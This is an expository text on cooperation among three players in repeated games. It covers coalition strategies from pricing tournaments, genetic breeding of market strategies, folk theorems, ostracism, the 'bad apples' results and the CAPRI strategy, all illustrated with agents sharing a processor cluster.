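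A rule like Marks's reduces this risk. If B had added 0.01 to its calculated action, it would have played 1.44 and A would have kept cooperating. But when C plays 1.40 and the partner stays at 1.44, a program that plays 1.45 earns 12.6 instead of 13.6, losing more than half of its gain from the coalition. At 1.46 it earns 11.36, less than it would if everyone defected. If the partner also moves up to 1.45, each loses only 0.1. A small margin is therefore worth adding if it often prevents a breakdown or leads the partner to follow, but a large one is not.

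### Other traits of a good program

Fader and Hauser also looked at other properties, including those Axelrod had identified. A *nice* program is never the first to defect. Three nice programs earn 20 each in every round. If one drops to 1.40, it earns 28 in that round, but if the others respond by dropping to 1.40 for good, it earns 12 from then on. It gains 8 once and loses 8 in every later round. Niceness is profitable because some rivals retaliate. Against two programs that each match their higher rival, the defector would keep earning 28.

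A *bounded* program keeps its moves between full defection and full cooperation. A program without a lower bound might punish its two rivals by playing 0.02 below the lower of their moves every round. If three such programs start at 1.40, they reach 1.30 after five rounds, where each loses 12 a round instead of earning 12. Too much restraint is also wasteful. If all three play 1.60, each earns 12, the same as under full defection.

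Envy also leads programs to go below 1.40. An envious program tries to maximise its share of the three players' total profit, even if its own profit falls. Suppose all three are at 1.40 and one drops to 1.36. Its payoff falls from 12 to 10.08, but each rival's falls from 12 to 8.8, so its share of the total rises. If all three are envious, they settle at about 1.36 and earn 5.1 each. In the terms used here, an envious program behaves like a malicious agent.

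Lack of envy matters even more in a coalition than in a two-player game, because coalition members always earn less than the defector. A program that did not let C get ahead would have to give up the coalition and earn only 12.

*Magnanimity* goes a step further and means showing slightly more restraint than one's own calculations call for, as with Marks's margin. The extra restraint gives the benefit of the doubt to a partner whose cooperation is uncertain, and it gives a program that responds to its rivals' restraint more room to increase its own.

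### How far the ranking depends on the entrants

A program can win a tournament without outscoring another program in any game. An example is a small tournament with three entries: a constant defector, a program that matches the lower rival, and COALITION. Each plays long games with every possible pair of partners, including copies of itself. The table shows what each program earns per round once play has settled.

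| Partners | COALITION | Match the lower rival | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two COALITION programs | 20 | 20 | 18.4 |
| COALITION and match-the-lower | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| COALITION and a defector | 13.6 | 12 | 12 |
| Two match-the-lower programs | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Match-the-lower and a defector | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two defectors | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Average | 16.27 | 16.00 | 13.07 |

COALITION wins with an average of 16.27. The defector beats two COALITION programs but does badly overall because most of its games are with programs that also defect. COALITION's lead over the program that matches the lower rival comes entirely from the game in which it finds a partner against a defector. The two would tie if the field had no defectors, or no second program that could join a coalition.

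Replacing the program that matches the lower rival with one that matches the higher raises COALITION's average to 16.53, because COALITION gains another possible partner. But the defector's average rises to 16.80, because it earns 28 a round from two programs that match the higher rival. The defector now wins the tournament, even though COALITION scores more than before, because the new entrant helps the defector more.

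Fader and Hauser's tournaments were much less sensitive to any single entry, because a field of 38 programs can form 8,436 different groups of three, and a field of 44 can form 13,244. The designers also tested their main result in "nice" and "nasty" environments, and programs that could recognise or encourage coalitions continued to do well. This is good evidence that their success did not depend on one particular field, but weaker evidence about programs that nobody entered. Someone who knows the field in advance may be able to write a program that exploits it.

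The same objection applies to Axelrod's tournaments, and it is harder to settle because their records are incomplete. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note that only a report survives from the first tournament, and that the entrants' Fortran programs survive from the second but the final tournament code does not.

The tournaments also made it unusually easy to find a partner. Every program could observe each rival's exact actions. Since all the entrants knew the payoff function, two programs could calculate 1.44 independently and recognise it in each other's play. On a real processor cluster, agents may observe only the total load and may have no information on how much a slowdown harms the others. They would then have to estimate both the coalition action and which agents were following it.

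### Breeding strategies instead of collecting them

After his win, Marks tried to improve on his entry using a genetic algorithm, which produces new strategies without new entrants. The algorithm starts with a population of random strategies and has them play. It then makes each new strategy by combining parts of two of the highest scorers, with an occasional random change. After many generations, the population usually contains strategies that do well against the opponents it has faced.

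The strategies need a form that a computer can cut and recombine. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma where each player remembers one round, there are four situations, because each player either cooperated or defected. A strategy is written as four digits, one for the move it makes in each situation, with 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. Two more digits describe an imaginary round before the game begins. Tit-for-tat is 0011, followed by 00 so that it starts by cooperating.

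*Breeding Competitive Strategies* (Midgley, Marks and Cooper, 1997) describes an early experiment in which Marks bred strategies against five programs from Axelrod's second tournament. Against these programs, always defecting scored 343, always cooperating 406, and tit-for-tat 422. The best bred strategy scored 447. It defected from the first round until the other player defected, then cooperated for the rest of the game.

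This strategy took advantage of programs that were slow to retaliate and cooperated with those that retaliated quickly. It would do very badly against a program that always defected, because it would cooperate in every round after the first. Marks calls such strategies "niche" because they succeed only in a particular environment. Midgley and colleagues conclude that the best strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on the opponents.

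### Three sellers in a real market

Midgley, Marks and Cooper then applied the method to a market with three main sellers. They used a statistical model of coffee sales in a regional American grocery chain to estimate the profits of Folgers, Maxwell House and Chock Full O'Nuts at different prices. Each brand could charge one of four prices, based on those Fader and Hauser had discussed. The highest stood for full cooperation and the next for a two-brand coalition. The third was the price a brand would choose if it considered only its own profit in a single round, and the lowest was the envious price. The researchers couldn't calculate these prices exactly, because a real market has no simple profit formula, so they chose four typical combinations of price and promotion from the sales records.

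With three sellers, four prices and a memory of one week, there are 64 possible situations. A strategy needs two binary digits to specify its response to each, plus six for the imaginary week before the start, or 134 in total. COALITION would fit this format, since it depends only on the rivals' last moves. But with one week of memory, a strategy cannot distinguish a seller that cut its price once from one that does so regularly. Remembering two weeks would raise the number of situations to 4,096, and three weeks to 262,144.

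Each generation had 25 strategies, which played 8,125 games of 50 weeks each. After 100 generations, all three brands charged their lowest price. No coalition had formed, although one of the four prices was meant to represent one. Marks, Midgley and Cooper explain in a follow-up paper, *Refining the Breeding of Hybrid Strategies* (1997), that a brand gains from a low price if its competitors are not also charging one. The bred strategies could not easily predict what their competitors would do, and became stuck with low prices and low profits.

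In the coffee model, unlike in Fader and Hauser's game, price cuts increased total coffee sales as well as moving customers between brands. Midgley and colleagues thought that the strategies would probably have settled on the cooperative price if the model had covered only market shares. The result leaves open whether breeding can produce coalitions, but it shows that having a coalition action available is not enough, and that the outcome depends on what the payoffs reward.

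The researchers next added two rules that the grocery chain followed. No brand could charge its lowest price two weeks in a row, and only one brand could charge its lowest price in any week. The strategies then began to take turns. They still cut prices too often, so the researchers also limited how much coffee customers could buy over time. Some of the later runs ended with every brand charging low prices, but the paper does not detail those results. In others, the brands continued to alternate and earned between 3.5 and 9.7 times the historical average profits.

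The store enforced the rule that kept the brands from all discounting at once, so their turn-taking is not an implicit coalition in the sense used here. It is closer to sharing a processor cluster where an operator allows only one agent at a time to run a large job. The agents still choose when to ask for a turn, but they don't have to trust each other to hold back.

The team also put bred strategies into the historical market one at a time, with the other brands repeating their past actions regardless of what the strategy did. For Folgers, 23 of the 25 strategies earned more than the human managers had, and for Chock Full O'Nuts 22 did. For Maxwell House, the largest of the three brands, only two did. The follow-up paper acknowledges the criticism that this test overstates the skill of the bred strategies, because the managers had no chance to respond.

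The follow-up gave each brand a separate population, added a fourth brand in one experiment and allowed eight prices in another. The simulation limited customers' purchases using an average of the previous seven weeks, so the limit did not apply in the first seven. In the experiment with eight prices, strategies soon emerged that exploited this flaw by charging very low prices in those weeks, building up large profits before the limit took effect. Marks and colleagues fixed the problem by no longer counting profits from that period.

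Breeding strategies against each other also makes progress harder to measure, because a strategy can improve without its score rising if its opponents improve too. The follow-up therefore proposed playing strategies from the hundredth generation against those from the eighth. A strategy that wins such a test may still depend on the market in which it evolved. Midgley and colleagues warned that their coffee strategies would not perform well if another major seller entered.

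## What keeps the pair together over repeated rounds

A program such as COALITION holds back because its author wrote it to. An agent that is free to change its strategy will hold back only if it would lose more in later rounds by defecting than it would gain immediately. The folk theorem describes which outcomes the prospect of such losses can support. How patient A and B must be to support a particular outcome depends on the payoffs and on whether C reacts.

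### The folk theorem for three players

Game theorists call a player's floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to, its guaranteed minimum or minmax value. For A, it is

v_A = min over B's and C's actions of (max over A's actions of A's payoff).

In the public goods game, it is 1. A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it with some set of actions, or on average by moving between several.

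*Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) states the result that Fudenberg and Maskin proved. If the feasible payoff combinations for three players fill a three-dimensional region, then the following holds for each feasible combination that gives every player more than its minimum. If δ is close enough to 1, the endlessly repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that yields exactly those average payoffs. "Subgame-perfect" means that every threat is worth carrying out.

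The public goods game meets the condition at ρ = 2 because its feasible region has volume. The region's corners are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), and the three orderings each of (1.33, 1.33, 2.33) and (0.67, 1.67, 1.67). The condition would fail if all three agents on the cluster earned the same reward, based on total throughput. Their payoffs would then lie on a line, and A could not make C worse off without hurting itself just as much. Manea reports that Abreu, Dutta and Smith later showed that it is enough to meet a weaker condition, that no two players have the same payoff function up to a change of scale.

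*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) describes strategies that show why the extra dimension matters. If C defects, A and B hold C to its minimum payoff for a fixed number of rounds. All three then switch to a new pattern of play that gives A and B slightly more than they would get if they had defected. If A refuses to help punish C, the others stop punishing C and punish A instead. This threat and the later bonus make it worthwhile for A to punish C even when doing so greatly lowers A's payoff during the punishment.

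Sometimes the harshest punishment requires the punishers to choose between actions at random, and their later rewards must then make them indifferent between those actions. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) shows that these rewards must be tuned exactly to the discount factor, and that players can sustain fewer outcomes without this tuning. This problem doesn't arise in the public goods game, because the harshest punishment is to withhold contributions, which requires no randomizing.

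### When one player never responds

Game theorists call a player that always takes the same action, such as a constant defector, a *commitment type*. If C is one, its action is a fixed part of the game, and the theorem still applies to A and B. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, prove a folk theorem in which each rational player's minimum is calculated with the committed players' actions held fixed. A and B are then playing a two-player game, and Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the theorem does not need the condition on dimensions when there are only two players.

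If C always withholds, the feasible payoffs change, and the most that A and B can both earn falls from ρ to 2ρ/3. When ρ is 1.5 or less, that is no more than their minimum, so they cannot sustain cooperation however patient they are.

The minimum can also change, because C no longer helps to punish. If C always contributed, A could always earn at least 1 + ρ/3, since B alone could not empty the pool. In Fader and Hauser's graded game, suppose no player may choose a number below 1.30. If B and C both choose 1.30 to punish A, A can earn at most −3.7. If only B chooses 1.30 and C stays at 1.40, A can earn 4.1. An unresponsive agent may therefore weaken the threats that A and B can make against each other.

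An agent can also react to others without being influenced by future rewards or punishments. Fudenberg and colleagues study games in which some players care only about the current round. They find that the folk theorem holds for the remaining players if it is restricted to outcomes in which every short-sighted player makes its best immediate choice. This result assumes players can observe how others randomise. In the public goods game, a short-sighted C withholds in every round, so A and B are in the same position as with a constant defector.

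The order of moves can change this. In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted player moves first and cooperates because a patient player can punish it within the same round. Similarly, if A and B could see C's choice before making their own, they could contribute only when C did. At ρ = 2, C would then earn 2 by contributing and 1 by withholding, so it would contribute even if it cared only about the current round.

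### How patient the pair must be

Suppose that a defection by any member of the cooperating group ends cooperation for good. If C always defects, A and B must apply this rule only to each other, because otherwise C's defection in the first round would end their cooperation.

Let R be a member's payoff while cooperation lasts, T its payoff in the round when it defects, and P its payoff in every round after that. Staying is worth R/(1 − δ) today, and defecting is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good if

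δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When all three players contribute in the public goods game, R = ρ, T = 1 + 2ρ/3 and P = 1. They therefore need

δ ≥ (3 − ρ)/(2ρ).

For a pair beside a constant defector, R = 2ρ/3, T = 1 + ρ/3 and P = 1, so A and B need

δ ≥ (3 − ρ)/ρ = 3/ρ − 1.

This is exactly twice as much.

| ρ | δ needed by three cooperators | δ needed by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.75 | impossible |
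| 1.5 | 0.50 | impossible |
| 1.8 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The factor of two comes from the number of partners a defector loses. A player that withholds gains 1 − ρ/3 in every round, starting immediately, but from the next round on it loses ρ/3 for each partner that stops contributing. A defector has two partners to lose in a group of three cooperators, but only one in a pair. A and B need more patience because C does not respond to their choices, rather than because it defects. If C always contributed, the patience they need would still be 3/ρ − 1, because C's token would add the same amount to their payoffs whatever they did.

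No other strategy can keep both members contributing in every round at a lower δ, because P is already a player's guaranteed minimum. Shorter punishments require more patience. At ρ = 2, a member of the pair gains 0.33 by defecting once and loses 0.33 in each round of punishment. One round of punishment is never enough, since the loss comes later than the gain. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. When all three cooperate, a defector loses 1 in each round of punishment, so one round is enough if δ is at least 0.33. A forgiving rule is therefore harder for the pair to sustain than for all three, which matters once players make mistakes.

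### Why the graded game is different

In Fader and Hauser's game, three players at full cooperation need almost the same patience as a pair at the coalition action.

| | Three players at 1.50 | Pair at 1.44, C at 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating, R | 20 | 13.6 |
| Payoff from the best defection, T | 28.33 | 15.21 |
| Payoff after cooperation ends, P | 12 | 12 |
| δ needed | 0.51 | 0.50 |

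A member of the pair loses much less if cooperation ends than it would with three cooperators, but it also gains much less by defecting. Both T − R and T − P are about a fifth as large, so their ratio hardly changes. In the public goods game, by contrast, the gain from withholding a token stays at 1 − ρ/3 while the loss from punishment halves.

The pair's temptation is smaller because it chooses a lower level of restraint. If three players all chose 1.44, they would need a δ of only 0.21, less than half what the pair needs at that level. Having only one partner to lose therefore still makes cooperation harder for the pair to sustain, but its lower level of restraint makes up for this.

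A less patient pair can go further in the same direction. If A and B both choose 1.40 + x while C stays at 1.40, the required δ is

1,008x/(80 + 8x), approximately.

For small x this is almost proportional to x. At δ = 0.25, A and B cannot sustain 1.44, but they can sustain about 1.42 and earn 13.2 each, three quarters of the way from 12 to 13.6. Any δ above zero allows some restraint. In the public goods game, contributing part of a token does not lower the threshold, because the gain from defecting and the loss from punishment both shrink in proportion to the contribution.

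### Punishing the third agent

A and B may also want to punish C for staying outside the coalition. In the public goods game, they can do this only by withholding their own tokens. At ρ = 2, A and B then lose 1/3 each per round, while C loses 4/3. Punishing C benefits A and B only if C changes its behaviour in response. Otherwise, they each keep losing 1/3 every round.

An exploiting agent, C, might give in if A and B withhold until it has contributed once. C would earn 0.67 instead of 1 in the round when it contributes alone, then 2 a round once all three cooperate. This is worthwhile for C if its δ is at least 0.25. A and B would also gain, since their payoffs would rise from 1.33 to 2.

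If A and B do not know what kind of agent C is, they can use punishment as a test. Suppose they withhold their contributions for N rounds and then resume, and that C contributes from then on with probability p. If C does not, they go back to cooperating as a pair. The test is worthwhile if p is at least (1 − δ^N)/(2δ^N). At δ = 0.9, a one-round test needs a 6% chance of success and a five-round test needs 35%. An eleven-round test would not be worthwhile even if success were certain.

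C may not believe a threat by A and B to stop contributing, because they prefer their coalition to mutual defection. If C expects them to resume contributing whatever it does, it can keep withholding and earn 2.33, more than the 2 it would get by joining. The threat is more believable when A and B cannot gain by cooperating without C. At ρ = 1.4, two contributors earn only 0.93 each, so A and B would stop for their own sake if C left. All three could therefore cooperate at any δ above 0.57, although A and B could never form a coalition on their own.

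In the graded game, A and B can punish C without giving up their coalition. If C abandons full cooperation, it earns 28.33 in the first round. If A and B then drop to 1.44 and stay there, C can earn at most 18.45 a round, less than the 20 it earned before, so it loses by leaving if its δ is at least 0.84. Dropping all the way to 1.40 would deter even a less patient C, with a δ as low as 0.51, but A and B would lose what they earn as a pair.

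### Punishment that reaches only the defector

A and B would not face this choice if they could make C worse off while continuing to cooperate with each other. Excluding C is the clearest way to do this. Its effect on the pair depends on whether C's share of the pool goes to A and B or is lost, as the next table shows for ρ = 2.

| Response to C's withholding | Payoff to A and to B | Payoff to C |
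|---|---|---|
| Keep contributing | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Stop contributing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exclude C, and nobody gets its share | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Exclude C, and split its share | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If A and B exclude C, it loses as much as it would if they stopped contributing, but they lose nothing. Even if C never changes its behavior, exclusion helps A and B if they can use what C would have taken, as they could with its processor time on the cluster. Sharing the pool between two also makes it easier for A and B to keep cooperating. At ρ = 1.8, they need a δ of at least 0.67 with C present, but only 0.11 if they exclude it and split its share.

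Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, analyse exclusion in a game that ends after a known number of rounds, where the usual argument rules out cooperation. Each round begins with a vote, and a single vote against a player expels it for that round. The remaining players then choose whether to cooperate. The model assumes that an expelled player does worse than it would in a group where everyone defects, and that this loss is larger than what a player gives up by cooperating. Voting does not reduce a player's payoff.

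In one equilibrium, members vote to expel anyone who defected, anyone who voted against an innocent player, and anyone who failed to vote against a guilty one. Everybody defects in the last round, so nobody has a reason to want a large group then, and members lose nothing by expelling someone who defected in the round before. This makes the threat of expulsion believable, and if players discount the future only a little, it sustains cooperation in every round except the last. If the game has no fixed end, a severe enough exclusion penalty can sustain cooperation even among players who are too impatient for ordinary threats to work.

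The result depends heavily on members losing nothing by expelling a defector. In the last round they are indifferent about whether to do so, so even a small direct loss would make them stop, and the threats in all earlier rounds would then no longer be credible. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that "a little morality", a small satisfaction from punishing wrongdoers, could keep members willing to expel. They also show that exclusion can enforce harmful customs. In an example with six players and two rounds, everyone would earn 200 by doing what they prefer, but fear of expulsion can keep them following a custom that leaves them with 125 each.

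Exclusion also requires a way to control access, which A and B lack on a cluster without quotas. Another possibility is for A and B to deal with each other separately, because in a game of separate pairs, one uncooperative player has no effect on what the others can do together. Hamburger's theorem splits the public goods game into two-player games. If A and B could move separately in each of these, they could cooperate with each other and defect against C. At ρ = 2, they would earn 1.5 each, C would earn 1, and the δ they need would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

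### Why a few constant defectors can ruin a large group

So far, A and B have known that C is the one who will not cooperate. But *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that in a large group where anyone might be a constant defector, cooperation almost disappears in every equilibrium, no matter how patient the rational players are or how well everyone can observe past actions.

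Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- *Anonymity.* A player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, not on which others they are.
- *A pairwise dominant action.* Whenever one player takes this action and another does not, the first earns more, by at least some fixed amount c. Commitment types always take it.
- *Smoothness.* The chance that the group contains n commitment types is close to the chance that it contains n + 1.

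Withholding is pairwise dominant in the public goods game because a player who withholds earns 1 more than a contributor in the same round. Smoothness holds, for example, if the group is large and each player has the same independent chance of being a constant defector.

Suppose the group contains n constant defectors and one rational player starts to imitate them. The others then see exactly what they would see with n + 1 constant defectors. When they can't predict the number of constant defectors in advance, their behaviour can depend only slightly on whether it is n or n + 1, so the imitator earns about as much as a real constant defector. In equilibrium, no rational player can gain by imitating them, so constant defectors cannot earn much more than rational players. But constant defectors do earn more whenever rational players contribute, so rational players must hardly ever contribute.

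To make this precise, Sugaya and Wolitzky scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and measure how detectable an imitator is with a number Δ. This is the largest difference that one extra constant defector makes to the probability of any event concerning their number. Rational players then take actions other than the dominant one in at most a share

(1 + c)Δ/c

of rounds on average, with later rounds discounted. The discount factor has no effect on this limit.

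The limit can be worked out for a public goods game with ρ = 2 in which each player has a 10% chance of being a constant defector.

| Players | Δ | Greatest share of rounds in which rational players contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | no limit |
| 100 | 0.13 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5% |

If all 1,000 players knew that everyone was rational, they could all contribute in every round at a δ of 0.5. If some players may be constant defectors, a group that stops at the first defection would stop almost at once. The group might instead agree to continue as long as no more than 100 players withhold. A rational player who withholds then saves almost a whole token in every round that cooperation lasts, and ends cooperation only if exactly 100 of the others are constant defectors, which has about a 4% chance. Changing the tolerated number doesn't help, because no exact number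 of constant defectors is much more likely.

Uncertainty about the number of constant defectors limits cooperation, even when that number is small. If a large group contains one on average, Δ is only about 0.37. But if everyone knew that the group contained exactly one, the theorem would impose no limit, because the group could tolerate one defection and respond to a second. A and B do this when they ignore C and watch each other.

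### Why rewards are not enough

Identifying the defectors does not necessarily solve the problem. In their 2023 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky drop anonymity and let players treat one another differently. They replace the pairwise dominant action with a *population dominant* one, which earns more than the group's average payoff by an amount proportional to the share of players taking other actions.

One example is a public goods game in which players can send each other money, with one cent lost from every dollar. The group can't pay its contributors enough to make contributing worthwhile, because all the money comes from other players and so doesn't raise the average payoff. A player that neither contributes nor pays anyone still does better than average, so rational players have the same reason as before to imitate it. In a large group with a smooth distribution of such players, voluntary contributions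 almost disappear.

Compulsory fines can restore cooperation, because they can push a defector's payoff below the average. More generally, the group needs a way to punish a defector more severely than everyone else. It can also help if some people are certain to be rational and have enough money, because they can pay contributors and stop paying anyone who doesn't contribute.

Whether players keep cooperating can depend on how much their help also benefits the rest of the group. Suppose players meet in random pairs and know whom they are meeting. When one helps the other, the helper loses 1, the partner gains 3, and everyone else in the group gains X. If X is below 1, patient rational players can always help each other, because refusing to help known defectors leaves the defectors worse off than average. If X is above 1, defectors gain so much from help given to others that cooperation collapses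 in a large group. In general, the limit on X is half the difference between the partner's gain and the helper's loss.

A group that can't target its punishments may do better by splitting up. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that if each player is a constant defector with probability ε, the best group size is of the order of 1/ε. Suppose a single constant defector destroys all cooperation in its group, and the gains from cooperating are proportional to group size N. A larger group then has more to gain but is less likely to cooperate. Its expected gain is proportional to N(1 − ε)^N, which is greatest when N is close to 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, the best size is about 100, and a group of that size has a 37% chance of containing no constant defector.

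When players meet in pairs, news of a defection also takes time to spread. The same working paper finds that even players who can identify each other must be very patient to cooperate in very large groups, because each learns about only one partner per round. If they can talk before each meeting and share lists of known defectors, they need much less patience.

### What carries over to three agents

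The limit on cooperation in large groups does not apply to A, B and C. With three players and independent types, Δ is never below 0.44, so under the formula, rational players can contribute in every round for any ρ between 1 and 3. Three agents also do not need to exchange lists of defectors if they can observe each other's actions.

Rewards can also induce a known exploiting agent to contribute. At ρ = 2, A and B could each pay C 1/6 a round to contribute. C would then earn 2.33, the same as it gets by withholding while A and B contribute, and A and B would earn 1.83 each instead of 1.33. A slightly larger payment would make C prefer to contribute. If a failure by either A or B ended all cooperation, both would keep contributing and paying as long as δ was about 0.38 or more. The other agents would notice immediately if A or B stopped paying, whereas in a large group such a player would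 be hard to distinguish from a constant defector.

However, to punish C alone, A and B still need exclusion, fines or separate dealings, just as a large group does.

A rational agent may also still be tempted to imitate a constant defector. Suppose A and B do not know whether C is a constant defector or an agent like themselves. If they plan to keep contributing as a pair whenever C withholds, a rational C earns 2.33 by posing as a constant defector and 2 by cooperating. C will therefore withhold, and only A and B will contribute when all three could have. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) rule this out in their folk theorem by requiring that a rational player expect to earn more by revealing itself than by imitating a commitment type, such as a constant defector.

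A and B can meet this requirement by contributing less often beside an agent that withholds. If they contribute in a share f of rounds, C earns 1 + 4f/3 by posing as a constant defector, which is less than 2 when f is below 3/4. If A and B are patient, they can contribute in just under three quarters of rounds, giving C a reason to join while still earning almost 1.25 each if C really is a constant defector.

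The limit is looser if A and B may also be constant defectors, because if C poses as one, there might be only one willing contributor left and no pair. If each of the three independently has more than a one-third chance of being a constant defector, patient rational players have no reason to pose, even beside a pair that contributes in every round. In the graded game, A and B do not have to hold anything back to discourage posing, since C earns less when the pair plays the coalition action than it would by cooperating fully.

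## Strategies that refuse to be outscored, and what that costs the pair

The members of an implicit coalition accept that C earns more than they do. Some researchers have instead looked for strategies whose users never fall behind anyone, even when players sometimes make mistakes. For the three-player public goods game, Murase and Baek set three requirements:

- *Efficiency.* If all players use the strategy, the share of rounds in which they all contribute approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer.
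- *Defensibility.* In the long run no co-player earns more than the strategy's user, whatever the co-players do and even if they conspire.
- *Distinguishability.* The user earns strictly more than co-players who always contribute.

A mistake here means a player does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes, and everyone sees what it did. Payoffs are averaged over an endless game without discounting, so the patience thresholds from the previous section do not apply.

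The third requirement guards against a slow decline. If unconditional contributors earn as much as everyone else, they can spread through a population by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

The first two requirements together make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose all three players use such a strategy and earn ρ each, and C then switches to something else. The three together cannot earn more than 3ρ, and defensibility prevents C from earning more than A or B, so C earns at most ρ and gains nothing by switching. This holds for any ρ between 1 and 3, so the players do not need to know the multiplier.

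Defensibility is also easy to check in this game. In any round, a player that withholds earns exactly 1 more than a player that contributes, so A falls behind C only if C withholds more often than A. A strategy is defensible if no co-player can keep adding to such a lead.

### What the search found

Murase and Baek began with strategies that depend on the last two rounds. Three players can produce 64 two-round histories, or 40 if it does not matter which co-player did what. A strategy prescribes one of two moves for each of the 40, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, strategies. To shorten the search, they first checked which responses to a constant defector were safe. Only 48 of 65,536 were, which left about 805 million complete strategies for a supercomputer to check. Of these, 3,483,008 were defensible, but none was also efficient.

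Defensible strategies make mutual defection hard to escape. Suppose all three players are withholding and A contributes by mistake. B and C each see the other still withholding and can't rule out that the other is a constant defector, so under a defensible strategy both keep withholding. Cooperation can restart only if two players make a mistake in the same round. But with two rounds of memory, two mistakes can also destroy full cooperation, so the players move back and forth between the two states no matter how rare mistakes are. Even the best of the defensible strategies produced full cooperation only about an eighth of the time.

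An efficient strategy must therefore preserve cooperation through any two mistakes. With such a strategy, if each player makes a mistake once in a thousand rounds, mutual defection ends about once in a million rounds and cooperation breaks down about once in a billion.

There are about 5 × 10^86 strategies with three rounds of memory, far too many to search, so Murase and Baek took 256 of the two-round-memory strategies that had come closest to meeting all three requirements and added rules for recovering from pairs of mistakes. This produced at least 256 strategies that meet all three.

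A full description of such a strategy specifies a move for each of 512 possible histories. Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, showed that one such strategy needs only ten internal states. They interpret these states as judgements, for example that both co-players are trustworthy, that one of them is not, or that the player should make up for its own defection.

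### Telling a correction from an attack

Murase and Baek also proved that in a game of n players (n ≥ 3), an efficient and defensible strategy needs at least n rounds of memory. They showed how a player with a shorter memory can mistake an attack for its own error.

Suppose A remembers two rounds and uses a strategy that restores cooperation after any two mistakes. B and C start withholding while A is still contributing, and continue until A withholds too. They then return to contributing, making exactly the moves they would make to restore cooperation if A had defected by mistake. A no longer remembers who defected first, so it acts as if it were at fault, and cooperation resumes. B and C have each gained a token relative to A, and can repeat this as often as they like. If A remembered a third round, it would see that everyone was withholding before B and C changed their moves, and could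 keep withholding.

B faces the same ambiguity when C withholds just after A does, and can resolve it only by checking the order and number of earlier defections.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, used such a count to construct a strategy for any number of players. They named it CAPRI after its five rules:

1. *Cooperate.* Contribute if everyone contributed in the last round.
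2. *Accept.* Contribute if, since everyone last contributed, no other player has withheld more often than you.
3. *Punish.* Withhold if, since then, another player has withheld more often than you.
4. *Recover.* If everyone has been withholding and all but one player then contribute in the same round, contribute.
5. *In all other cases,* withhold.

In an n-player game, a player using CAPRI remembers the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is five rounds when there are three players. Rules 2 and 3 apply only while the last round of full cooperation is within memory. The first three rules also require every two players' defection counts over the remembered rounds to differ by fewer than n.

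The table shows what happens at ρ = 2 if all three use CAPRI and A withholds once by mistake.

| Round | A | B and C | Payoff to A | Payoff to B and to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholds by mistake | Contribute | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | Contributes (accept) | Withhold (punish) | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | Contributes | Contribute | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In round 2, B sees C withhold, but C has now withheld as often as A and B have, so B has no reason to punish C. Over the first two rounds each player earns 3 instead of 4, and cooperation then continues. The same mistake would have ended cooperation between players using the three-player tit-for-tat described earlier.

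In simulations where players made a mistake once in 10,000 moves, three CAPRI players all contributed in 99.7% of rounds, and four did so in 97.8%. These figures are for the very long run. If three players fall into mutual defection at this error rate, they need two simultaneous mistakes to escape it, which takes about 33 million rounds on average.

Misreading a move does more damage than making the wrong one. Suppose A contributes in round 1 but B thinks it withheld. B's count of A's withheld contributions is then one too high. B withholds to punish A, the others punish B, and when A and C think everyone is level, B still sees A ahead. By round 7 nobody remembers a round of full cooperation, and all three withhold. Murase and Baek argue that CAPRI players will eventually recover from such errors if the errors are rare enough, since everyone agrees about the history once all have been withholding.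 But on a cluster that displays only its total load, misreadings could easily be more frequent than recoveries.

### The price of never falling behind

Now suppose C always withholds. Each time A contributes, C gains one token on A, and A can never win it back. To avoid falling behind on average, A must contribute in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, and so must B. Two CAPRI players that start by contributing stop after the first round and earn 1 each per round from then on. At ρ = 2, they would have earned 1.33 each per round if both had kept contributing.

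Every defensible strategy has this drawback, however long its memory. Defensibility depends only on who withholds more often, not on ρ, which affects whether A and B gain by cooperating. In Murase and Baek's simulations against randomly chosen strategies with one round of memory, CAPRI players mostly behaved like constant defectors.

In Fader and Hauser's graded game, staying level can mean giving up even more. If C drops from 1.40 to 1.36, as an envious program might, A still earns 8.8 by staying at 1.40. To draw level, A would also have to drop to 1.36 and would earn only 7.2. This problem doesn't show up in the public goods game, where withholding keeps A level with C and is also A's best move in a single round.

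A defensible strategy is still useful, partly because it gives an exploiting agent an incentive to cooperate, which a pair that always contributes does not. If A and B both use CAPRI, C can earn 2 by cooperating but no more than 1 by always withholding. At ρ = 2, CAPRI earns A and B more on average than unconditional contribution if the probability that C responds to this incentive is above one third.

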